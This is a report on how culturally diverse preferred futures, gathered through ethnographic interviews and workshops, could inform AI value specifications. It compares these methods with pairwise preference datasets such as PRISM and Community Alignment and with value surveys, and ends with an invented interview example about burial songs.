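# Eliciting Culturally Diverse Preferred Futures to Inform AI Value Specification

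## What a value specification is and how a preferred future could inform it

A value specification is any explicit or learned statement of how an AI system should behave, for example which requests a chatbot should refuse, how frank it should be with someone who is ill, or whether it should take sides in a family quarrel. People can write one, or a machine can infer one from people's choices. When developers consult the public, they mostly ask people to choose between model answers, or they borrow the results of questionnaires about values. Anthropologists and futures researchers instead interview people at length about the life they want, or bring a community together to build alternative futures and judge them. We don't yet know whether those methods would reveal values that the usual ones miss, or whether developers could use the findings.

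### Three forms of specification

Written rules, which can be as short as "be honest", are the most familiar form of value specification. OpenAI publishes a long document of such rules, the Model Spec, and describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles.

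A reward model is a value specification learned from human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt, such as two drafts of a resignation letter, and mark the better one. The reward model learns from many such judgements to score any answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The scores reflect whatever the raters cared about, but the rule for assigning them isn't written down anywhere.

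An evaluation test specifies behaviour by defining what counts as a pass. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) told GPT-4o to answer 72 survey questions, each with two possible answers, as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, and compared the results with those of real respondents. A developer who adopts this test defines a good model as one that reproduces national survey results. The task format also mattered. For India, the similarity score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 when the model reasoned before choosing, though the margins of error overlap. When the researchers asked for editorials or radio answers instead, they could not classify between 29% and 40% of the outputs, depending on the country, as taking either side.

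### Preferences, values and preferred futures

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case of a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and turns to ChatGPT. The case helps to distinguish preferences, slogans and values. A preference is a ranking of one answer over another, such as one that recommends keeping the baby over one that recommends an abortion. When asked for a statement instead, many people will offer a slogan, "pro-life" or "pro-choice". A value is a reason for choosing that a person would defend. The paper similarly defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Under that definition, people who rank the two answers in opposite orders may still agree that the chatbot's words should be kind, supportive or compassionate.

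A preferred future is one that a person or group wants, and it includes a way of life in which their values are realised. One person might describe a town where the girl has an aunt, a pastor or a nurse to go to the same evening, and where a chatbot's job is to get her to one of them. Another might want her to be able to settle the matter without anyone in town ever knowing. Both could sincerely name compassion as their value and still want quite different things from the chatbot.

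Futures researchers distinguish a preferred future, which someone wants, from a possible one, which could happen, and a probable one, which someone expects to happen. The difference is easy to miss in an interview. A parent who says that AI will teach most lessons by 2045 may be predicting something they feel resigned to, and a developer who reads the prediction as a wish would wrongly conclude that the parent approves.

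The image of the future, one of the field's central ideas, comes from the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, who wrote *The Image of the Future* (1955). It is the picture of coming life that a person or group holds and acts on. Polak thought such images help shape the course of history. That is hard to test, but a developer needs only the smaller claim that people act now on some picture of what is coming, and that this picture varies between groups.

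### Can preferences stand for values?

Much research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values, treats preferences and values as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not specify a group of people whose values a model should follow. The sample grew out of four well-known papers on training models from human preferences, so it was likely to contain a high share of preference-based work. The finding about reliance on preferences is more reliable than the paper's classification of accounts of values as "thin" or "thick", that is, whether they placed values in a social setting, because annotators agreed about 86% of the time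 on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles but only 53% of the time on the "thin" or "thick" label.

There are good reasons to rely on preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) recounts that economists have long treated preference satisfaction as a workable proxy for welfare, on the grounds that people's lives go better as they get what they prefer. Preferences are also practical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the "preferentist" approach but grants that a reward function is useful because it is compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation.

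Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim only at realising human preferences, should start out uncertain what those are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that the uncertainty matters because people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine that pursues a wrong one is dangerous. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests that engineers will install a morality of their own. He also rejects the charge that relying on preferences flattens cultures. In a reply printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that a machine could keep a separate model of each person on Earth, and an action that affected only people in China would then reflect what those people want. Where groups conflict, somebody has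 to make trade-offs whatever the method.

Russell's preferences are much broader than a choice between two drafts of a letter, though. They "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", and the machine must predict which life each person would prefer. That life is close to a preferred future. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, raises the problem that there are too many possible lives for anyone to picture, so someone must first narrow them down. Interviews and workshops are one way to do this, and they give the people concerned a say in which lives to keep. A defender of preferences in Russell's sense therefore has no reason to object to asking about futures. The remaining disagreement is about whether small choices between answers are enough evidence of those preferences.

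Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a ranking leaves out how a person reached a decision. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as honesty and kindness, weighs the results against each other where that is possible, and then decides. A pairwise comparison captures only the decision, so two raters can pick the same answer for unrelated reasons and then disagree on the next prompt. Sometimes a person can't weigh the results against each other. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better and the two are not equal either, but a reward model has to give each a number. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up another of their points, that a rater who marks the better answer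 is judging whether it meets some standard for answers of that kind, which may not be what any user wants.

Even a sincere preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (lowered to match what people can get). According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people also form preferences while using a system, so a developer who measures only satisfaction cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. All of these problems also arise in interviews about preferred futures. A community may describe a modest future because it has few options, and years of using chatbots will influence how anyone imagines 2045.

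Anthropologists go further and doubt that people hold ready-made values that researchers can simply collect. Smart and colleagues draw on David Graeber, who described value as "the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves", in some form that their society recognises. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, identifies three assumptions in alignment work: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a value is suitable to optimise once it is precise enough. Clifford Geertz's study of Balinese cockfights illustrates the problem. Men staked much of a year's income at even odds on the visibly weaker bird. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they preferred to lose money, but Geertz saw that they were showing allegiance and saving face. He used the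 term "thick description" for accounts that include what an act means to the people involved.

The cockfight example shows that choices can mislead an observer who lacks context, but not that raters' choices between chatbot answers mislead to the same degree, or that a two-hour interview can supply the context that long fieldwork did. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that fieldwork of one to three years is impractical for AI, and that anthropology built many of its concepts in the service of colonial administrators who classified people from outside.

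Both camps also face a problem of authority. *Position* (2026), which favours aligning AI to human aspirations and not to human flaws, rejects preferentism, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction. Negotiation among people who hold such preferences risks endorsing them, so the paper proposes a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, with wide room for differences beyond it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) had already made the underlying point that nobody can work out what ought to be done by studying what people already do or believe. Gabriel instead seeks fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. A preferred future is likewise a fact about what some people want, which might include excluding their neighbours, so it can inform a specification but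 not determine it by itself.

Preferences seem a reasonable stand-in where people already agree on what a good answer looks like, as with a summary or a working piece of code. They are weakest where people use the same word but mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found this in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from a diverse group of participants. Participants looked like they agreed on truthfulness until the researchers coded their open-ended responses, which contained conflicting definitions of it. This took no new interviews, so an inexpensive open-ended question may reveal some of what ethnographers claim their own methods reveal.

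### What a preferred future could add

The most valuable thing a description of a preferred future could supply is a consideration that nobody had listed. Someone has to choose which comparisons to show people, and Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons. A researcher can't discover whether a person values integrity without first thinking to ask about, say, keeping promises under pressure. A person who describes a whole way of life can bring up things the researcher didn't think to ask about. Schmer-Galunder notes that the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Indigenous nations in North America, weigh the effects of a decision on seven generations. A rater who holds that principle cannot express it by choosing between two answers to a question about selling a woodlot if both answers deal only with this year's price.

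A preferred future could also settle what a word means in a particular setting. A rule that a model should treat users with respect does not define respect. Edelman and colleagues give the example of bowing in greeting, which in some places is how people express respect, rather than a means to some further benefit. Professions differ in the same way. Li observes that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and patient advocacy, and physicians on accurate diagnosis, though both accept the same principles of medical ethics. Someone describing a good clinic of the future might mention that the staff address an old man by his title and tell his eldest daughter the diagnosis first. A developer would then know what "respect" covers for that speaker, and that it may conflict with the patient's own right to be told.

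Finally, a preferred future could set limits on where AI should act. Both options in a pairwise comparison are AI responses, but people describing the life they want can leave AI out of parts of it. Schmer-Galunder cites the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's observation that a gift returned at once becomes a transaction, because the delay is part of what makes it a gift. An AI assistant that promptly reciprocated on its owner's behalf would undermine the practice even if it did the task well. Others might want no AI at a funeral, or none in teaching grandchildren the family's language. A developer would need a rule about when AI should stay out, which could not come from ranking condolence messages.

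Nobody can tell from a vision of society in 2045 alone how a chatbot should answer a question today. Even much plainer texts can be too vague for this. Edelman and colleagues cite a principle from a public exercise in writing a constitution, "The AI should be fun", and think it impossible to apply meaningfully across contexts. They also show that "be helpful to users" does little to settle what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, because giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the concepts can each pass for help. A story about 2045 is vaguer still, and a developer could quote from it in support of almost any rule. Such an account is evidence for a rule only if an outsider can trace each step from the speaker's words to the rule and to a test that a model could fail. An account that doesn't meet this condition may still be good ethnography.

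### Four ways of asking

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two model answers and judges which is better. Developers can collect these judgements in bulk and train on them directly, but the person can choose only between the answers shown. In a value survey, many people, usually a nationally representative sample, answer the same fixed questions about values. This shows how opinion varies across a population, but only on the questions the survey's designers thought to include.

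An ethnographic interview is a long, fairly open conversation in which people describe their lives in their own terms. The version closest to this report's subject is Ethnographic Futures Research, the anthropologist Robert Textor's method of asking what changes people want, fear and expect. In a futures workshop, members of a community build or discuss several alternative futures together and judge them. They hear one another's reasons, and some may change their minds about what they want during the workshop.

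## Collecting values by pairwise comparison and by survey

In pairwise collection, one or more models write answers to a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss". Raters choose between these answers, called the candidate set, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) uses this prompt as an example because people want very different answers to it. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one that tells them healing takes time.

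### From choices to rewards

The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters chose one of four answers, the developer can split each choice into three comparisons, pairing the winner with each loser, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The developer still doesn't know how the losers compare with one another.

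Suppose that 100 people compare the two replies about loss and 90 choose the secular one. Under the formula, the odds of 9 to 1 equal exp(r(a) − r(b)), so the gap in reward must be ln 9, about 2.2. The gap is the same whether the 90 think a machine should not talk about God or merely found the religious reply long-winded. It is also the same whether the other 10 slightly preferred the religious reply or found the secular one hurtfully cold. In effect, the model treats the share of people who prefer an answer as a measure of how much better the answer is. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that raters cannot separate what they want for themselves from what they think would be good for everyone.

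The developer can see that 10 people dissented only if it keeps every vote, and even then the votes don't show what they objected to. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several judgements into a single label. They cite evidence that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to plain mistakes. They want dataset builders to publish each person's judgement and to collect ratings and written descriptions alongside comparisons.

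### PRISM and the search for more varied raters

Early preference datasets came from small groups. Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness had 115 annotators. To hear from more kinds of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and roughly matched the British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

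Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and about how a chatbot should behave. They then had six short conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM's raw data are therefore ratings, which researchers can convert into comparisons. A rating captures how strongly someone prefers an answer, but two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores, such as 80 and 60.

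The results depended on who did the rating. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, though this could be partly chance because rankings based on 100 people were noisy. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside other models. In the survey, nearly all participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their answers on whether it should align with their values varied widely, with an average of 54.

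It is less clear how much the ratings reflected values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a language model to sort the reasons that participants gave in their written feedback on the PRISM conversations about values and controversies. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The rate for values was 5.7% in the quarter of answer pairs that expressed the most similar values. It rose to 15.5% and 13.9% in the middle quarters, then fell to 10.4% in the quarter that differed most.

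The 11.4% is probably an underestimate, because Kirk and colleagues asked for feedback on the conversation as a whole, not for the reason behind each score, and because an answer can seem helpful when it fits the reader's values. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals, but stylistic features like these explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) argues that PRISM has a different fault: it assumes that varied users will have varied preferences and that varied models will give varied answers, but the answers were culturally very similar. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to test reward models for particular countries, and singles out the pairs on which a country's raters depart from the global pattern. It cautions against treating those pairs as authentic cultural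 values without ethnographic validation, which it does not attempt.

### The candidate-set problem

Zhang and colleagues write that someone who can choose only between an apple and a banana cannot show that they wanted a mamey, a fruit from Central America. The woodlot owner who thinks in terms of seven generations has the same problem. Recruiting more landowners does not help, because they will all choose from the same answers.

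To find out how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues compared what people choose with what models write. They placed both on two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified as the main dimensions along which answers to the World Values Survey vary. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

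The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with four answers. For most prompts, these were one from each end of an axis, a balanced one, and the default answer from Meta's Llama model. Then 21 models gave their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed those answers on the same axes. On answers that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4o matched their labels 80 to 91% of the time.

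People in all five countries were spread widely over the chart, while the models' English answers almost all fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. In English, the models matched only 41% of human preferences, in the sense that 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both axes as the models' lowest scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it may overstate how far people are from the models.

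Four answers written independently by the same model usually don't differ enough in the values they express. At least one answer was traditional in only 15% of candidate sets, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help, because the wording varied more than the values did. In response to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and followed with a question about what was on the user's mind.

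To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose to 53%. In one answer to the procrastinator, GPT-4o now suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and in another it defended slowing down for a chat as worthwhile in itself. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling because one answer of a given kind makes a second of the same kind less likely.

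They then tested whether a model could learn the missing values from PRISM. They kept PRISM's opening prompts but replaced the participants' choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which picked whichever answer was closer to a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare each trained model with the original model. A win rate of 50% meant the trained model had not learned the value. One training method was direct preference optimization, which uses chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With this method, the larger Llama model's win rate for traditional values was 53% when it learned from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 82% when it learned from answers that a single model had written to be diverse.

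PRISM's answers were of some use, since fine-tuning on them produced win rates of 60 to 65% for survival values. But the experiment shows that the 1,500 participants' ratings could have taught a model little about traditional values, however clearly the participants held them. A judge with one value in mind is much easier to learn from than a real person, and even the judge's choices taught the model little about traditional values. Because the judge stood in for the participants, the experiment doesn't show what they wanted.

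### How far Community Alignment repairs the fault

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the opening turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three answers that Llama had generated to be diverse and one default answer. Unlike PRISM, which had one person per prompt, Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each judged, so researchers can see how opinion divided on the same question.

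For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. One liked an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which identifies a value that a score alone would not show. This improves on PRISM, where participants commented only at the end of a conversation. But annotators had to write their explanations in English, even if they were reading answers in Hindi or Italian, so that the company managing them could check quality everywhere. Some people's reasons may not come through well in a second language, and people who knew no English could not take part.

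The choice of prompts also limited what annotators could reveal. Llama generated the shared prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the dataset does not include ten people's judgements of the same answers to those prompts. It is therefore most informative about disagreement on everyday matters, such as travel plans or career advice, and less informative about the subjects on which one would expect cultures to clash.

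The range of values on offer still depends on Llama, so a reply that considers seven generations will appear only if the model generates one. Zhang and colleagues did look for values beyond their own list. In a pilot on the discussion platform Remesh, about 200 people in each country could write the answer they would have preferred, and the researchers coded these answers. The two survey axes stood out as especially important, though the samples were small and each person saw only 14 prompts. The large study then measured diversity mainly on those two axes, so the rise from 15% to 60% shows that the remedy works for a value that survey researchers had already identified. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem.

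The two axes also explained little of the difference between countries on everyday prompts. Most of the variation was among people within each country. The study does not show whether Brazilians and Italians want much the same range of answers from a chatbot or differ in ways that these axes do not measure.

### What a value survey measures

In a value survey, interviewers might ask which qualities children should learn at home and offer options such as independence and obedience. The two main programmes are the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two agreed on a shared core of questions for their 2017–2022 round. The combined data, known as the Integrated Values Survey, cover 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Trained interviewers usually speak face to face with at least 1,200 people per country,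 in nationally representative samples.

Because a survey asks everyone the same questions, a researcher can compare Japan with Brazil, or Japan now with Japan twenty years ago. The comparison is fair only if people understood the questions in the same way. Two people may both say that family is very important to them, when one means a spouse and two children and the other means a lineage that includes the dead. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Survey researchers test for such problems by checking whether answers to related questions correlate in the same way in every country. If people who value obedience in children also tend to value religious faith in one country but good manners in another, "obedience" probably means different things in the two countries. The test can reveal a problem, but somebody has to talk to respondents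 to find out what they meant.

Even a question that everyone understands may reveal little about what people want in a particular case. Bravansky and colleagues note that people can act very differently on values with the same name. To measure this gap, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and gave them a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. Each person then chose a realistic chatbot question, ranked the values that mattered in answering it, and wrote an answer.

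The questionnaire predicted the rankings poorly. It put two values in the same order as the person later did in about 53% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the values people listed into the questionnaire's ten categories, and mistakes at that step would pull the figure towards 50%, so the true connection between questionnaire and rankings may be somewhat stronger. But priorities also shifted with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about their own life choices. A developer who knew only that someone values conformity would not know whether to favour it when that person asks whether to leave the family business.

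Yao and colleagues' procedure avoids part of the candidate-set problem, since participants wrote their own answers and could add values missing from the list. It also showed when participants gave the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both thought media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation, the first because information should be accurate and the second because false information threatens public order. However, participants had to choose from a pool of questions that another language model had screened, so the procedure could not capture concerns missing from that pool.

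In the same study, groups of different age, gender, region or ethnicity within one culture differed almost as much on the questionnaire as the four cultures did from one another. A model that matches the national average for Singapore may therefore suit few Singaporeans.

### Turning survey answers into training data

Survey answers are too terse to train a chatbot on directly. One option is to adapt them while staying close to the original questions. *VISTA* (2026) converts the World Values Survey answers of 5,652 American and British respondents into questions with two possible choices. This adds little to what respondents said, but the resulting questions are about general attitudes, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot.

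Agarwal and colleagues sorted the 59 groups of questions in the Integrated Values Survey and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They excluded those about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each sample to its country's mix of age, sex and education.

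For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and demographic details and wrote five triplets, each with a question the person might ask a chatbot, an answer they would prefer and an answer they would like less. A second step expanded the short answers into fuller, chatbot-style ones. The paper reports about 500,000 triplets in total, but five triplets for each of 2,000 people and 41 groups of questions would make 410,000.

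One triplet comes from the survey record of a Brazilian woman in her fifties who had not gone beyond lower secondary school. Survey interviewers ask people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or never would. In the triplet, she works in a factory that has had two accidents in a month, and asks whether to join her co-workers in an unofficial strike for safer conditions. The answer she supposedly prefers is that she should not join, but should protect her job and her family's stability and take the matter to human resources or a government safety agency.

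The language model invented nearly all of that. If the woman told an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike, she was not thinking of a factory where people were getting hurt, and might have answered differently if she had been. She might also have had other reasons, such as loyalty to an official union or a bad memory of an earlier strike. The instructions required the model to "take sides" and give a strong values-based argument for each answer, so it had to supply reasons that were not in the survey data. A chatbot trained on the triplet learns these invented reasons along with the real answer.

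Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged that 98% were true to the respondent's answers. This check established that the preferred answer leaned the same way as the respondent's survey answers, but not that the respondent would have endorsed it. They also found a few cultural errors, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Converting the survey answers into triplets preserved a good deal of information. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% of the time using the triplets, compared with 20% for guessing.

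To test whether a model could learn from the data, Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They scored each version on 900 dilemmas and compared the scores with the country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training cut the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). For India, an equal number of triplets based on fictional Indian personas cut the error by 7.0%, while survey-based triplets cut it by 18.1%, so the real answers seem to contribute something.

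The models' errors were still large. The average error for India fell from 1.30 points to 0.94 after training, on GLOBE's seven-point scale, but the five countries' actual profiles differ from one another by only 0.49 points on average. The five trained models were also too similar, with only 18% of the variation found among the actual profiles. A different training method raised that to 30%, so the original method seems to be responsible for some of the lost variation.

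Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluators picked the newly trained model over the untrained one 66% of the time and over a model trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time, though the second result could be due to chance. The comparisons used prompts on which the models differed most, which makes a preference easier to detect but may exaggerate how often users would notice one.

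The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of values in their country, and the paper does not report which one they preferred. The distinction matters because people's picture of their community is not the same as what its members individually want. One Japanese evaluator described a society that prizes harmony, then said they personally cared more about individual expression. Yao and colleagues found that language models imitating members of a culture come closer to what people think their community values than to what those people value themselves. Evaluators could therefore judge a model's answer more typical because it repeats a stereotype that everyone recognises. An Indian evaluator praised one answer as "quintessentially Indian" because it proposed a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion. That detail probably came from a language model's general knowledge of India rather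 than from the survey answers.

### What comparisons and surveys do well

Only a large sample can show how common a view is. Thirty long interviews in one Brazilian town might produce a vivid account of what people there want from a chatbot, but a developer could easily mistake it for what Brazilians in general want. That would be risky, because the 3,000 Brazilians in Zhang and colleagues' survey disagreed widely.

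Comparisons and surveys are also cheap for the number of people they reach. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500. Community Alignment cost more per person, at $28 to $90 an hour, but recruited in five languages. PLURAL needed no new interviews, and the same procedure would work for the other 72 countries in the survey.

Other researchers can check the results of pairwise comparisons and surveys. Much of what we know about PRISM's weaknesses comes from people who downloaded the dataset and tried something that Kirk and colleagues had not, such as swapping in new answers or sorting the written feedback. Survey programmes can also repeat a question word for word years later to see whether opinion has changed, whereas interviewers cannot repeat a conversation exactly.

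Finally, comparisons are already in the form that training requires. Agarwal and colleagues trained each country's model on about 18,000 pairs with a single graphics processor. There is no established way to turn a two-hour interview about the life someone hopes for into training data, and whoever does so will have to make many of the same additions that a language model made to the Brazilian woman's answer. But an interviewer can at least ask her why she would never strike, and whether two accidents in a month would change her mind.

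## Interviewing people about the futures they want, fear and expect

Robert Textor developed Ethnographic Futures Research (EFR) at Stanford to find out how people would like their whole way of life to change. In *A Handbook on Ethnographic Futures Research*, Textor (1980) describes it as ethnography, the close study of how a group of people live, adapted to research on the future. He first used it in 1977 and revised it as he learned from each project.

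### The steps of an EFR interview

The researcher first decides whose future to ask about and how far ahead to look. Interviewees talk about the future of their own social group, such as the nurses of one hospital or the families of one fishing village. Twenty years is a reasonable horizon, long enough for schools, jobs and technology to change but short enough for a parent to picture a child grown up. Looking further ahead does not necessarily make people more imaginative. Sools's *Back from the future* cites a study in which people filled more distant futures with more of their culture's standard life milestones.

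The interviewer then asks for optimistic, pessimistic and most probable accounts of that future. *Exploring Ethnofutures* (Jeffery, English-Lueck and colleagues, 2023) specifies that the accounts should be plausible, so a nurse's optimistic future could include a fully staffed ward but not a cure for every disease. It also describes the interview as semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer fixes the main topics beforehand and improvises the follow-up questions.

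When people are asked about the future of a fishing village, they may talk only about fish. The interviewer can prevent this by asking how different parts of life would look, such as family, work, schooling, health and worship. At the end, the interviewer can read back a summary so the interviewee can correct it. When researchers later compare the interviews, they look for what people share and for cases where one person hopes for something that another fears.

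Candy and Kornet (2019), in *Turning Foresight Inside Out*, quote a later version of Textor's central question. The interviewer asks which "potential changes in your sociocultural system" the person wants, fears and expects, given the trends they see, rather than what is going to happen. Having three separate answers distinguishes a wish from a resigned prediction, such as that of the parent who expects AI to teach most lessons by 2045.

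Interviews can't fully separate what people want from what they expect, because people tend to wish for things they think are possible. A nurse who thinks hospitals will never hire enough staff may leave a fully staffed ward out of the future she wants, and the researcher may conclude that she doesn't mind the shortage. It helps to ask what she left out because it seemed impossible.

The answers are poor forecasts. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation where several ethnographers use the method, acknowledged this in its obituary of Textor, but said that the answers show people's values and ideas about how change happens. *Little Dramas Everywhere* (English-Lueck, Ladner and Sherman, 2021) compares the interview to a projective test, in which a psychologist learns about people from, for example, what they see in an inkblot. A person's account of the future shows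 where they think things will fail and what they would count as success.

Textor hoped that EFR would counter ethnocentrism, which he defined as being "excessively centred in one's own culture", and tempocentrism, the same fault with regard to one's own time. A developer in California who assumes that a good assistant answers every question itself may be ethnocentric. Pairwise comparison encourages tempocentrism because raters judge answers to the things people ask chatbots now, whereas an EFR interviewee describes life twenty years ahead.

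### An invented example: the burial songs

In an invented example, a researcher asks a grandmother in a fishing village to describe a good life there in twenty years. In her description, a girl asks an AI about the burial songs, and the AI sends the girl to her aunt.

A developer could take this to mean that AI should not discuss sacred songs, that it should encourage children to talk to their families, or that it should refer people to an expert when it might be wrong. These readings would call for different responses if the girl asked about a lullaby or if the aunt lived abroad. The interviewer can change one detail of the story at a time to find out which reading is closest to what the interviewee meant.

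The interviewer first asks what should happen if the AI had a perfect recording of every song. The grandmother says it should still send the girl to her aunt, so accuracy is not her main concern. Asked what would happen at the aunt's house, she says the aunt would put the girl to work in the kitchen, tell her whom the family had sung each song for, and teach her one of them. The girl would learn the rest when she was older. For the grandmother, then, learning a song includes learning about the dead and being judged ready.

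The interviewer then asks what the AI should do if the aunt had died. The grandmother says it should help the girl find another woman in the family, who could teach her by phone. She cares more about who teaches the song than about whether the teacher and the girl are in the same room. She doesn't mind the AI telling the girl what the songs are for, because a child who has just lost somebody shouldn't be met with silence. When the interviewer asks about a student from the city who wants the words for an essay, she says the decision isn't hers alone.

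In the interviewee's pessimistic future, the girl learns the songs from her phone and sings them perfectly at the funeral, but nobody has visited the aunt in a year, because the songs had given children a reason to go. In the future the interviewee thinks most likely, the children don't ask anyone about the songs. A developer who knew only her fear might make the chatbot refuse all questions about the songs. Her forecast suggests that a blunt refusal could do harm, because a girl who asks is already unusual and might not ask again.

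The follow-up questions also introduced ideas that the grandmother had not raised. She mentioned the aunt herself, but the interviewer suggested the perfect recording. A useful transcript shows who raised each idea, and a researcher should give more weight to what she said about the aunt.

### What makes an interview ethnographic

An ethnographer spends time where people live, works with the categories they use themselves, and observes what they do as well as what they say. Two hours with the grandmother would not be enough for this. A researcher who stayed for several months might attend two funerals and, at the second, find teenagers practising from recordings on their phones that the aunt had made and sent round. Without seeing this, the researcher would not have known to ask whether the grandmother had been describing an ideal, or whether she doesn't object to a phone as long as the aunt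 chooses who gets the song.

A researcher who spent time in the village might also learn that "burial songs" was their own category. People there might distinguish songs that anyone can sing during the wake from songs that only relatives sing at the grave, and have no word that covers both. A model that followed the grandmother's wishes for "burial songs" would then withhold songs that everybody in the village sings freely.

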